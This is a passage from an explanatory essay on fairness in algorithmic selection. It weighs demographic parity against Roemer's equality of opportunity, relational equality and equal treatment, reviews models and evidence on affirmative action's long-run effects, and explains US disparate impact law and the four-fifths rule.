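Heidari and colleagues use Roemer's rule to derive equal predictive value. In their example, students on an online course get a prediction of whether they will pass a difficult oral exam, and those who fail must wait a year to try again. The students benefit from passing, not from the prediction, so Heidari and colleagues treat the exam result as the benefit and the prediction as the measure of effort. A job applicant, however, benefits from being selected, and with selection as the benefit, the same rule leads to demographic parity.

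### Plans that admit the top share of each school

Some American universities select students in nearly this way, treating each high school as a group. A 1997 Texas law guarantees students in the top tenth of their high school class a place at a public university in the state, although the most popular campus now sets a stricter limit. California has a similar scheme. The share of students with a guaranteed place is the same at every school, even if average test scores differ widely.

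Arif Khan and colleagues recommend a more general version, in which a university ranks applicants only against others in similar circumstances and admits the best from each group. This goes further than the bonus points Fishkin would give to students whom a test underrates, because the university would rank applicants this way even if the test predicted everyone's performance perfectly.

A plan that equalizes admission rates between schools does not necessarily equalize them between races. Suppose two schools have 1,000 pupils each, and the university admits the top 100 from each. Half of all pupils belong to group A and half to group B. Within each school, members of group A are twice as likely as members of group B to be in the top tenth, perhaps because their families are richer.

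| Make-up of the two schools | Group A's rate | Group B's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each school has only one group | 10% | 10% |
| Each school is 90% one group and 10% the other | 11.3% | 8.7% |
| Both schools are half A and half B | 13.3% | 6.7% |

The plan produces parity between racial groups only if the schools are completely segregated. As schools become more mixed, the plan does less to equalize the groups' rates, unless the differences within schools shrink too. It therefore supports full equalization between schools but usually only partial equalization between races.

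### Whether rank measures effort

Roemer attributes every difference within a type to effort. If Anna left school after three years to look after a sick parent, she still ranks below Alice, and Roemer counts her lower rank as less effort. He accepts that his method cannot tell effort from luck and that it counts natural talent as effort. He calls this assumption conservative because it makes the resulting policies less generous to disadvantaged people than they should be.

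In a later essay, *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, Roemer compares Jack, a white man from an advantaged background, with Jill, a black woman from a disadvantaged one. Both are at the 60th centile of income for their type, so they count as having tried equally hard, even if Jack studied many more hours. Roemer adds that this makes sense only if a causal theory explains why Jill's circumstances made studying harder. Without such a theory, part of the difference between the types might come from choices that people are responsible for, and the rule would wrongly remove that part.

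The essay raises a further difficulty for university admissions. Roemer thinks that children are not responsible for what they do before an age of consent, perhaps 16. Most of what puts a 17-year-old in the top tenth of her class happened before then. By Roemer's standard, her rank mainly reflects circumstances that the list of types left out, such as how quiet her home was. Roemer answers that policy has to get things approximately right, and that compensating children early would leave fewer differences to correct later.

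Selectors also see only the people who apply. Suppose a town has 1,000 men and 1,000 women. All the men apply for a job, but only the 100 best-qualified women do, because the others expect a rejection. If the employer takes the top 30 per cent of applicants of each sex, it hires a man at the 75th centile of all men in the town but rejects a woman in the middle of the female applicants, who is at the 95th centile of all women. Equal selection rates among applicants therefore follow from Roemer's rule only if the applicants are a fair sample of their groups.

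### Which groups to compare

The choice of circumstances largely determines who benefits. Roemer and the labour economist Julian Betts studied American men who were teenagers in the late 1960s and asked how the government should have divided school spending to equalize their later opportunities to earn. When they defined types by parents' education alone, the best policy spent about five times as much per pupil on the most disadvantaged type as on the most advantaged. But it would hardly have changed racial inequality. Black men's share of the lowest-paid fifth would have fallen from 38.1 per cent to 35.3 per cent.

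Betts and Roemer then added race to the circumstances. The best policy now spent far more on black pupils than on white ones, and the average wage was about 2 per cent lower than under equal spending. They took this to suggest that a policy has to use race directly to reduce racial inequality, although other characteristics might have nearly the same effect.

If a university groups applicants into types by both race and parents' education and admits the same share of each type, it also admits the same share of each race. If the types leave race out, black and white applicants with equally educated parents may still be admitted at different rates.

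There is also no obvious place to stop adding circumstances. Roemer counts 128 types using two categories each for sex, race and rural or urban background, and four levels each for IQ and parental income. Each new circumstance leaves fewer differences to attribute to effort. If the list explained everything about people's records, everyone within a type would have the same record, and the selector could only choose among them at random.

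### Where the ranking argument stops

Roemer thinks the weight given to equal opportunity should depend on how soon the people selected will serve others, so he does not want every position to go to people by rank within their type. Nobody wants professional basketball teams to give short players an equal chance, because millions of fans would enjoy the games less. In his view, early schooling should aim only to equalize children's achievements, medical schools should consider both opportunity and merit, and surgeons' final exams should consider merit alone. If admitting more disadvantaged students to medical school made surgery worse, Roemer would conclude that the remedy has to begin earlier.

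His formula is to raise the outcome of the worst-off type at each rank, which does not always require equal outcomes. With a fixed number of places, it leads to equal selection rates. But if a bank can lend to more people in group B without refusing anyone in group A, the formula gives the bank no reason to reduce group A's rate.

*Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) allows for intermediate positions. It evaluates each type's prospects separately, then combines them with a formula that penalizes gaps between types more heavily the more the planner dislikes unequal opportunity. The framework is about incomes but can also be applied to selection rates. The lender in the earlier example makes 940 loans, approving 56 per cent of group A and 38 per cent of group B. To make the two rates equal, a planner who averages their square roots would give up at most about 9 of those loans, and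 one who averages their logarithms at most about 17. Either planner would accept a gap if equal rates required giving up more.

The case for separate rankings ends when the groups' circumstances no longer differ. A single ranking of all applicants would then be just as fair to both groups, even if their members' choices still led to different selection rates.

### Goods that everyone deserves equally

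The model of Heidari and colleagues gives a simpler argument for demographic parity. Equalized odds followed from the assumption that only qualified applicants should get the good. If everyone should get it instead, the advantage (what people get minus what they should get) is 0 for everyone selected and −1 for everyone rejected. Because everyone is equally deserving, equality of opportunity compares whole groups rather than people with the same label. The groups have the same chances exactly when the same share of each is selected.

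The argument from equal claims supports full equalization without requiring a label, a wrongdoer or any history of injustice. It requires that people have equal claims to a good and that getting it is worth the same to all of them. Examples include a rescue service with too few boats, as in the rescue drone case, and a popular state school that must apply the same admission terms to every local child. The same reasoning covers burdens that everyone should share equally, such as jury service or random searches at an airport.

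Heidari and colleagues give a medical example that does not fit their own result. They suppose that all patients equally deserve the right care, and that an unpleasant examination helps people who have a disease and harms those who do not. A perfect test would give every patient what she deserves but would violate demographic parity if the disease were more common in one group. Because the patients have equal claims to a correct decision rather than to an examination, the example supports equal accuracy, or equal error rates if one compares patients who have the disease with each other.

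Jobs and loans usually do not fit the description either. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) observes that a job lottery might satisfy both distributive justice and demographic parity, yet it "feels far from fair". Applicants who would do the job well seem to have a stronger claim to it than those who could not do it at all.

Equal claims to be selected are more plausible among people who meet a minimum standard. Arif Khan and colleagues describe a law firm that chooses interviewees by lottery from all applicants with a paralegal's certificate. The lottery gives every certified applicant the same chance. But if 60 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B are certified, group A's selection rate is twice group B's. Equal claims among certified applicants are no reason to close that gap, unless the firm should not have required a certificate.

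For the most basic goods, however, equal chances may not be enough. Los Angeles County used an algorithm to decide which homeless people would get scarce housing. In *Affirmative Algorithms: Relational Equality as Algorithmic Fairness*, Marilyn Zhang (2022) objects that even a lottery would leave some people without a home. If everyone has a claim to the good itself, a fair chance of getting it is only second best, and demographic parity stops mattering once there is enough for everybody.

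### Integration and equal standing

Zhang takes this objection from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who thinks equality is about how people relate to each other rather than how much each has. In Anderson's theory of relational equality, nobody should dominate, exploit or marginalize anybody else, and everyone needs certain basic capabilities. People need food and shelter as human beings, education and a free choice of occupation to take part in the economy, and voting rights and freedom from stigma as citizens. They do not need equal amounts of everything. For example, people in the United States need a working knowledge of English but not a doctorate in it.

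Anderson has also defended affirmative action as a means of integration. When groups live, study and work apart, members of the excluded group miss out on contacts and training, and other people know them mainly through stereotypes. Hiring more of them brings the groups together as colleagues. This argument is about future benefits, so it avoids the objection to the compensation argument that preference in hiring often helps the people who suffered least. An applicant who has suffered little may be just as able to help integrate a workplace.

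Integration depends on who works at a firm, not on the rate at which the firm accepts applicants. Suppose group B makes up 40 per cent of a city but only 10 per cent of a firm's applicants, because its members expect to be unwelcome. If the firm accepts all groups at the same rate, group B gets 10 per cent of the new jobs. To integrate its staff, the firm might have to accept group B's applicants at a higher rate or persuade more of them to apply. A firm with well-integrated staff could have unequal rates for a year or two without harming anyone's standing.

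Equal rates can also leave a hierarchy in place, as when a firm hires equal shares of men and women but makes most of the men managers and most of the women their assistants. *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (2022) applies Anderson's theory to hiring algorithms and criticizes ideas of equality that consider only material goods. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues that reformers should look beyond single decisions to the social relationships and institutions around them. The argument from equal standing therefore supports whatever equalization is needed to end exclusion, which may be more or less than parity. The argument no longer applies once the groups relate as equals, even if their selection rates still differ.

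### Lower risk scores for Black defendants

Zhang applies Anderson's theory to programs that predict whether a defendant will commit a crime if released before trial. Her argument has four steps:

1. Detention takes away basic capabilities. It exposes people to violence and disease, often costs them their jobs, and in practice keeps many of them from voting.
2. Where many residents are already in jail, each further detention also harms families and neighbours, and weakens churches and other local networks.
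3. Incarceration rates are much higher in many majority-Black neighbourhoods than in majority-white ones, because of past and present injustice. The same decision therefore does more damage there.
4. If courts use these programs at all, the programs should give Black defendants lower risk scores, so that courts detain fewer of them.

Zhang's conclusion does not depend on arrest records being biased. She would want a program to release some Black defendants who would go on to commit minor offences, even if it could predict every crime. Equalized odds, by contrast, always permits a perfect predictor.

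Zhang's argument does not lead to demographic parity either. Suppose a court detains 40 per cent of Black defendants and 25 per cent of white ones. Her argument is a reason to lower the 40 per cent rate, but not to lower it to 25 per cent in particular. She proposes lowering scores "slightly" and leaves the amount to democratic decisions in each place. The additional crimes must not, however, make people so unsafe that they lose basic capabilities themselves. She thinks this is unlikely, because most offences before trial are not violent. In Washington, only 1 per cent of released defendants committed a violent crime before trial.

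The harm to neighbourhoods depends on where defendants live, so race is only a rough guide to it. Detaining a white defendant from a heavily policed neighbourhood removes a parent or a worker, while detaining a Black defendant from a wealthy suburb may do less damage to the people around him. Stigma is more closely tied to race, since jailing more Black people strengthens the false association between Black people and crime. Zhang allows that other communities might qualify for lower scores in some cities. The reason for lower scores would disappear wherever incarceration rates became low and similar across communities and the stigma faded.

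### Demographic parity as equal treatment

Researchers have also linked demographic parity to a tradition that generally opposes redistribution. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) discuss the liberalism of Milton Friedman and Robert Nozick, which many people would call libertarianism. In their account, this tradition requires institutions to treat individuals equally, whatever their group. Machine learning researchers turned this into a requirement of equal outcomes for groups and measured it by demographic parity.

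Mougan and colleagues think this translation fails. If one group is much more likely to repay, a lender can equalize approval rates only by preferring some members of the other group to applicants who are more likely to repay. The lender would then treat individuals unequally to equalize the groups' results.

Equal rates can also hide different treatment. The lender that Hardt and colleagues imagined, for example, chooses carefully in only one group. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) gives a version in which the selector accepts women by lottery, each with an 80 per cent chance.

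Mougan and colleagues give an example in which two differences between groups cancel out. Suppose a lender adds a score for income to a score for payment history. Group A averages +2 for income and −2 for payment history, while group B averages −2 and +2. If the two scores vary in mirror-image ways, the totals have the same distribution in both groups, and any cut-off gives equal selection rates. But the lender favours group A on income and group B on payment history. Ferrara, a co-author, uses the same kind of case in his 2026 thesis to argue that auditors should examine how a model reaches its decisions as well as the results.

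Mougan and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test. They use Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide each prediction into the contributions of inputs such as income. A model treats groups equally if these contributions have the same distribution in every group. To check this, an auditor trains a second model to guess people's group from the contributions alone. If the second model does better than chance, the first fails the test. Because the contributions add up to the prediction, apart from a constant, any model that passes also gives the groups the same distribution of predictions, which is demographic parity. A model can satisfy demographic parity and still fail the test.

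This definition of equal treatment is hard to reconcile with the tradition it is meant to express. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns more than $40,000 and ignores everything else. It applies one rule to everybody, but if group A's members earn more, income contributes more to their scores and the lender fails the test. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), Mougan's doctoral thesis, links equal treatment with blindness to certain characteristics and counts policies against affirmative action as one expression of it. A lender that is blind in this sense can still approve different groups at very different rates.

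Heidari and colleagues describe a stricter version of libertarianism that lets a company use any algorithm, even one that uses race or sex, as long as it violates nobody's basic rights. Arif Khan and colleagues deny that this is a form of equality of opportunity, because it equalizes nothing.

If equal treatment means ignoring group membership, it supports demographic parity only as a by-product, when the groups have equally good records. If the records differ, a selector who ignores group membership has no reason to equalize selection rates and is not allowed to do so by setting a different cut-off for each group.

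## Whether equal selection rates reduce disadvantage over time

People who defend demographic parity as a remedy assume that selection benefits those selected. Whether it does, and whether equal selection rates bring the groups' qualifications closer together, are empirical questions. Analyzing a single round of decisions can't answer them, because the analysis treats the number of qualified people in each group as fixed. Patty and Penn note in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* that research on algorithmic fairness typically treats this number as fixed. Economists often treat skill as something people acquire when they expect to benefit from it, in which case the selection rule can change how many people in each group are qualified.

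### How a parity rule affects the incentive to learn

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, model employers who fill two kinds of job. Anyone can do the ordinary job, but only workers who have acquired a skill can do the better one. Events happen in this order:

1. Each worker decides whether to acquire the skill. The cost varies from person to person but has the same distribution in both groups.
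2. An employer learns each worker's group and the result of an imperfect test, but not whether the worker has the skill.
3. The employer has a belief about how common the skill is in each group. It uses this belief to set a standard for each group, and gives the better job to everyone who meets it.

Workers foresee the standard when they decide whether to learn the skill. Their reward for learning is the value of the better job multiplied by T − F, where T is the chance of getting the job with the skill and F the chance without it. T and F are the group's true and false positive rates. The reward is small when the standard is so high that hardly anyone gets the job or so low that nearly everyone does. In equilibrium, the employers' beliefs are correct because the standard they set leads to the share of skilled workers they expected in each group.

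Several beliefs can be correct in this way. Suppose the better job is worth $10,000 to a worker, and the cost of learning the skill varies evenly across workers from zero to $10,000. Half of skilled workers pass the test and half get an unclear result. A quarter of unskilled workers get an unclear result and the rest fail. An unskilled worker in the better job costs the employer three times as much as a skilled one brings in. The employer then gives the better job to workers with unclear results only if it thinks at least 60 per cent of their group has the skill.

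If employers think well of group A, they accept its members who have unclear results. Learning the skill then raises a worker's chance of getting the better job from 25 to 100 per cent. That increase is worth $7,500, so 75 per cent of the group learn the skill. If employers think poorly of group B, they reject its members who have unclear results. The skill is then worth only $5,000 to a worker, and 50 per cent learn it. Employers' experience confirms both beliefs, although the groups started out identical.

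Suppose the government requires employers to give the better job to equal shares of both groups, and group B is a tenth of the workforce. The cheapest way to comply is to keep the same standard for group A and lower the standard for group B until even most group B workers who fail the test get the job.

| | Group A | Group B before parity | Group B after parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the better job with the skill | 100% | 50% | 100% |
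| Chance without the skill | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Share who acquire the skill | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Share who get the better job | 81% | 25% | 81% |

Group B's share in the better job more than triples, but the number of its members with the skill falls by half, because most of them can now expect the job without it. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. Employers still correctly believe that members of group B are less likely to have the skill, so they would go back to rejecting those with unclear results if the government dropped the requirement. In another equilibrium, 75 per cent of group B learn the skill and employers treat everyone alike, but this equilibrium is unstable. If slightly fewer people learned the skill, employers would have to relax the standard, and then even fewer would learn it.

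### When parity ends a stereotype

Whether a stereotype can survive depends on how a group's selection rate changes with the standard, s, once workers have responded to it. Let q(s) be the share who acquire the skill:

selection rate = q(s) × T(s) + (1 − q(s)) × F(s)

A higher standard lowers a group's selection rate by making the better job harder to get, but it can also raise the rate by persuading more people to learn. If the rate always falls on balance as the standard rises, each rate corresponds to only one standard. Requiring equal selection rates then forces employers to use the same standard for both groups, so the same share of each group learns and the stereotype must end.

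If the selection rate rises over some range as the standard gets stricter, two different standards can produce the same rate. In the example, 81 per cent of a group get the better job under either group A's standard or group B's much laxer one. Coate and Loury prove that a stereotype can then persist despite equal selection rates for some combinations of pay and profit, as long as the disadvantaged group is small enough.

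As a rule of thumb, they expect parity to end stereotypes if the test reveals little about skill, or if the average worker would find the skill a poor investment even under the best incentives. Neither condition holds in the example, where failing the test proves that a worker lacks the skill and the average worker in group A gains $2,500 by learning it. Even if a stereotype ends, the result may not be an improvement, since employers might come to think worse of group A instead of better of group B.

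Equalized odds has a more direct effect in this model. It gives both groups the same T and F, so the reward for learning is the same. With equal costs, the same share of each group learns, and demographic parity follows, though both groups could still settle at 50 per cent instead of 75. Coate and Loury consider a similar rule, which requires employers to treat workers with equal test results equally, but set it aside because a regulator rarely has all the information an employer uses. Equalized odds is also hard to check here, because employers never find out which of the workers they rejected had the skill.

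The groups may also start out unequal. Suppose bad schools make the skill harder for group B to acquire, and employers judge both groups accurately. A modest preference for group B narrows the gap in jobs. But if standards are fairly low, it widens the gap in skill, because it weakens group B's incentive to learn and strengthens group A's. If standards are high, the same preference narrows both gaps. Coate and Loury think rewarding workers directly for their advancement would be more reliable than making employers promote them.

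*Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2018) reports experiments that first created discrimination between groups of workers and then subsidized firms for hiring from the disfavoured group. The subsidies practically eliminated the discrimination, whatever their size or duration. Patronizing equilibria are therefore not inevitable, although a subsidy leaves firms freer than a fixed selection rate does.

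### Loans that raise or lower credit scores

Selection can also change people after the decision. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study a bank whose loans affect borrowers' credit scores. In their simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change is:

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

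A loan therefore raises the borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan lends only if that chance is at least 80 per cent. It refuses people between 67 and 80 per cent, although a loan would raise their scores on average. Below 67 per cent, a loan on average lowers the borrower's score and loses the bank money.

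Suppose a bank lends to group B's applicants in the order ranked below. The last column gives the change in the average score of the whole group, including people who get no loan.

| Share of group B approved | Chance of repayment in the last fifth added | Change in group B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +12.0 |
| 60% | 40% | 0 |
| 80% | 10% | −25.5 |

Without a fairness rule, the bank approves 20 per cent of group B. Demographic parity helps group B if the common approval rate is 40 per cent, produces no improvement if it is 60, and does harm if it is 80. Liu and colleagues call the graph of these changes the outcome curve. It rises and then falls because each additional set of borrowers is less likely to repay than the one before. The rate the bank chooses depends partly on the size of the groups. If group B is small, the bank loses less by raising group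 B's rate than by turning away profitable customers in group A, so the common rate is close to group A's. Coate and Loury's employers also lower their standards most when the minority is small.

Equal true positive rates can likewise help, do nothing or harm. They can lead to too many loans, as demographic parity can, but also to fewer loans than group B would get from a bank that cared only about profit. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants. In group A, 600 have a 90 per cent chance of repaying and 400 have a 50 per cent chance. In group B, 200 have a 90 per cent chance and 800 have a 1 per cent chance. A bank that approves only applicants with a 90 per cent chance approves 73 per cent of those who would repay in group A and 96 per cent in group B. The most profitable way to equalize these rates is to reject about 48 of the group B applicants it would otherwise approve. Demographic parity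 never reduces group B's loans in this way when a bank that cared only about profit would approve a smaller share of group B than of group A.

Liu and colleagues conclude that there is no general rule for which criterion gives better results. They identify a class of cases in which equal true positive rates avoid harm that demographic parity would cause. In these cases, the two groups' score distributions have the same shape, but one group's is shifted lower.

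They also ran a simulation with the American credit scores from 2003 that Hardt and colleagues had used, for a population that was 18 per cent black and 82 per cent white. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of black borrowers, while equal true positive rates raised it by about as much as unconstrained lending did. When the bank lost ten times as much, no rule lowered the average. Such a cautious bank rejects many people whom a loan would help, so a fairness rule can do more good.

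Measurement bias has a similar effect. If the bank underestimates group B's ability to repay, it lends to the group too rarely, and both criteria become more likely to help. An institution that suspects this bias in its records therefore has more reason to adopt either criterion.

The model assumes that people who are refused a loan keep the same score on average, but a refusal may lead them to lose a house or a business. It also covers only one round of lending. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the approval rate that raises group B's average score most, within a limit on lost profit. In the table that rate is 40 per cent, whatever group A's rate is. This rule fits the idea of a remedy better than parity does, but the bank has to predict how loans affect borrowers as well as who will repay.

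### Whether the groups converge

Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, follow two groups through many rounds of selection. If b is the share of a group that is qualified, the share in the next round is:

next b = b × f₁ + (1 − b) × f₀

Here f₁ is the proportion of qualified people who stay qualified, and f₀ is the proportion of unqualified people who become qualified. Both depend on how many qualified and unqualified members of the group the selector has just accepted. In university admissions, the change is between one year's applicants and the next, not within the same people. The model assumes that both groups respond to selection in the same way and that the selector knows exactly who is qualified.

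If 60 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B are qualified, the selector can achieve parity by accepting 30 per cent of each group and turning away half of group A's qualified applicants. Or it can accept 60 per cent of each, including 43 per cent of group B's unqualified applicants. It compares the profit it would give up in group A under the first policy with the loss it would make in group B under the second, and chooses the policy that reduces its total profit less.

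Equalizing selection rates by turning away qualified people from group A makes the groups equally qualified in the long run from almost any starting point, provided that qualified people are at least as likely as unqualified people to be qualified in the next round. But group A then has the same low selection rate as group B, so it tends to fall to group B's level. The population ends up no more qualified than it would have been without the equal-rate rule, and possibly less.

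Accepting unqualified people from group B can train them, or it can weaken their reason to prepare. Mouzannar and colleagues could not guarantee that equal selection rates lead to equality, and the rule may even prevent groups from converging when they otherwise would have. If the rule does lead to equality, the population ends up at least as qualified as it would have been without it. That is the better result for a rule meant as a remedy, but the selector chooses its policy based on its own losses.

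Equalized odds changes nothing in this model, because a perfect predictor already satisfies it and the groups may still settle at different levels of qualification. In Coate and Loury's model, equal error rates equalize skills because people respond to their own chances with and without the skill. In this model, people respond to how many members of their group the selector accepts, and it accepts fewer from group B because fewer of them are qualified.

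### Black employment at federal contractors

The field evidence comes from policies that favoured disadvantaged groups but did not require equal selection rates. If benefits follow something like the outcome curve, the first additional places may help while later ones do harm. The effects of a policy that went part of the way towards parity therefore do not establish what the effects of reaching it would have been.

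In 1965, an executive order required companies with US government contracts to take affirmative action in employment. Larger contractors had to make a "good faith" effort to employ minorities at least in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. This standard was looser than parity among applicants, and it compared a contractor's employees with qualified local workers rather than with its applicants. Enforcement was also light, with officials reviewing about 1 per cent of the covered workplaces in 2004.

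Conrad Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017) tracked workplaces from 1978 to 2004 as their companies gained and lost contracts. In the five years after the affirmative action duty first applied, the Black share of employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after a company stopped being a contractor. An increase of 0.8 to 1.3 points across the American workforce would have closed the gap in joblessness between Black and white people at the time. The duty had little effect on women's employment.

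The increase was just as large at companies that never won another contract, which suggests that expecting one was not the main reason companies kept hiring more Black workers. Miller thinks part of the explanation is that the duty led employers to invest in better ways of judging applicants, such as job tests, trained personnel staff and links with schools and employment agencies, which remained useful after the duty ended. He describes the evidence for this as suggestive and cannot rule out other explanations, such as employers changing their beliefs about Black workers.

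The continued growth does not fit a patronizing equilibrium, in which employers return to their old standards as soon as they can. But it does not directly test Coate and Loury's model, because a duty on some employers barely changes the reward for skill across the labour market. In their model, employers can comply only by lowering standards, whereas the employers Miller studied could also learn to find qualified people they had overlooked.

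An earlier study by Kurtulus found a much smaller effect, less than 0.1 points, which faded within about four years. Miller attributes the difference to the studies' different comparison groups. Kurtulus compared current contractors with all other firms, including former contractors whose Black share was still rising because of the duty. Miller compared firms that had ever been contractors with firms that never had.

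Court-ordered hiring quotas for American police forces were closer to a fixed selection rate. Miller and Segal found that the gains in Black employment lasted after the quotas ended but stopped growing.

### California's ban and the mismatch dispute

A university can also admit a student who is not prepared for its courses. The mismatch hypothesis holds that students admitted to a selective university through a preference would do better at a less selective one, where their classmates are similarly prepared. If so, a ban on preferences should help them.

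In 1998, Proposition 209 ended racial preferences at California's public universities, which made it possible to test their effects. Before the ban, in 1994 and 1995, Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants to Berkeley with mid-range grades and test scores were 80 percentage points more likely to get in than other applicants with the same academic record.

Bleemer (2021), in *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209*, linked everyone who applied to the University of California as a first-year student from 1994 to 2002 to later degrees and to wages in the state. He compared how outcomes changed for minority applicants with how they changed for white and Asian applicants with similar academic records. After the ban, minority applicants went to less selective universities, and their results got worse:

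- Among the quarter with the weakest records, the share who earned a bachelor's degree fell by 4.3 points.
- Across all minority applicants, the share with a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics fell by 1.0 point, and the share with a graduate degree by 1.3 points.
- Average wages between the ages of 24 and 34 fell by about 5 per cent.

These averages include many applicants whose choice of university the ban did not affect, so the effect on the others was probably larger. The fall in wages came from Hispanic applicants. Bleemer found no clear fall for Black applicants, although there were fewer of them and the estimate is less precise. Minority applicants' relative wages were already declining before the ban. The fall remains when Bleemer adjusts for this trend, but without the adjustment it is sensitive to assumptions about how the trend would have continued.

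The ban also discouraged applications. About 250 fewer Black and 900 fewer Hispanic students applied each year, and almost 80 per cent of them would probably have got into at least one campus. Selection rates exclude these students because they never applied.

Bleemer compared white and Asian applicants who just missed Berkeley's admission threshold before the ban with those who just met it. The two groups did about equally well later, though he cannot rule out some benefit from admission. On these estimates, the preferences helped minority students more than they harmed the applicants who lost places.

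In *Affirmative action and university fit*, Arcidiacono and colleagues viewed the ban more favourably. They found that minority graduation rates rose by 4.35 points after it, and that better matching between students and universities explained 18 per cent of the rise, or about 0.8 points. Even on their figures, most of the rise had other causes.

Bleemer replies that their data recorded grades and test scores too coarsely to show how the students had changed. When he uses exact scores, the apparent effect on graduation disappears. A university's graduation rate can also rise because weaker students now go elsewhere, whether or not those students graduate. Bleemer followed applicants wherever they enrolled, so his results are better evidence about whether the preferences helped them. The results count against mismatch for the average applicant, but some applicants may still have been better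 off at a less selective university.

California's universities gave some applicants an advantage in admission but did not require equal admission rates across groups. Bleemer's results concern the students who lost that advantage. If parity had required the universities to admit applicants further down their rankings, those additional students might have gained less or been worse off.

### Enrolment since 2023

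In 2023 the US Supreme Court ended racial preferences in admissions nationwide. *Black enrollment is waning at many elite colleges after affirmative action ban* (Binkley, 2025) reports figures for 20 selective colleges. At almost all of them, Black students made up a smaller share of new students in 2025 than in 2023, and at some the share was as low as 2 per cent. Bloomberg's *College Diversity Drops Again as Trump Ramps Up Scrutiny* (2026) covers 27 elite colleges. Over the same period, the Black share of first-year students fell at 25 of them, and Hispanic enrolment fell at 21.

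According to The Hechinger Report, more Black and Hispanic students enrolled at four-year universities in autumn 2024 than a year earlier. But Black enrolment fell or stayed level at nearly all of the 85 colleges that accept a quarter of applicants or fewer. This pattern resembles students' move to less selective universities in California.

FutureEd, an education think tank, describes a study that tried to separate the effect of the ruling from other trends. The study compared enrolment with that at military academies, which could still consider race, and at public colleges in states that had already banned racial preferences. Among minority students who scored above 1300 on the SAT, the ruling lowered the share enrolling at highly selective colleges in autumn 2024 by as much as 10 percentage points.

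A college's share of Black students depends on who applies and who accepts an offer as well as on its selection rates, so these figures do not show how far the colleges were from parity before or after the ruling. The first students admitted after the ruling began in 2024, and most have not finished their degrees. Once their graduation rates and earnings are known, researchers can check whether the fall in wages that followed California's ban has recurred nationally, and whether Black graduates, for whom Bleemer found no clear effect in California, have lost income.

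## How discrimination law treats the two justifications

The 2023 admissions ruling concerned disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. American law also covers disparate impact, where a neutral practice can be unlawful discrimination because of its unequal effects. Courts allow preferences for a disadvantaged group only for certain reasons, sometimes including past discrimination. They allow unequal selection rates when an employer can justify them by the demands of the job.

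### Unequal rates and the demands of the job

The doctrine of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Before 1965, a Duke Power plant in North Carolina employed black workers only in its lowest-paid department. The company then opened the other departments to them, but required a high school diploma, passing scores on two aptitude tests, or both. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men in the state and 12 per cent of black men had finished high school. White workers without diplomas who were hired before the diploma rule did the same jobs well.

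The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company, because neither requirement was significantly related to job performance. It held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

The justices noted that black workers had received a worse education in segregated schools. The Court required Duke Power to stop rejecting people for lacking schooling that the work did not need, but not to make up for the schools, which the company had not run. This rule resembles Hellman's principle that an employer should not compound an injustice, but it is narrower, because an employer may still turn away someone like Aliyah if the job requires the skills that her school failed to teach.

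Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A case now has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact.

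The doctrine starts by comparing selection rates, as demographic parity does, and then turns to qualification. An employer may keep a job-related test however unequal the results are. The test does not have to satisfy equalized odds either, since a job-related test can still reject a larger share of the qualified people in one group than in another.

Equal selection rates do not always protect an employer. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 per cent of black candidates and 80 per cent of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted 23 per cent of black candidates and 14 per cent of white candidates, and argued that these final rates made up for the test. The Court disagreed because Title VII protects individuals, and promoting other black candidates did not help one who had failed a possibly irrelevant test.

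### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of disparate impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The employer must then validate its procedure, for example with a study showing that high scorers do the job better.

The rule requires less than parity. If the lender with 940 places were an employer, it could comply by moving 38 places from group A to group B, whereas parity would require it to move 90. The rule also leaves several questions open:

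- **Chance.** A firm that hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women fails, but would pass with one more woman. A firm that hires 50 per cent of 10,000 men and 42 per cent of 10,000 women passes, although chance could hardly explain the gap. The guidelines therefore allow for statistical tests as well.
- **Rejections.** If a firm accepts 98 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women, it passes easily, yet it rejects women five times as often.
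- **Who applies.** The guidelines let officials take account of people who never applied, but only if the employer's own conduct discouraged them.
- **Qualification.** The rule makes no use of a label. The worse predictor in the earlier example passes and the better one fails, so only the employer with the better test has to justify it.

Another provision of the guidelines treats a test as potentially unfair if one group scores lower and the difference does not show up in how well people do the job. This is closer to base rate tracking than to equalized odds, because it compares the gap in scores with the gap in job performance rather than comparing the groups' error rates.

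### Identified and societal discrimination

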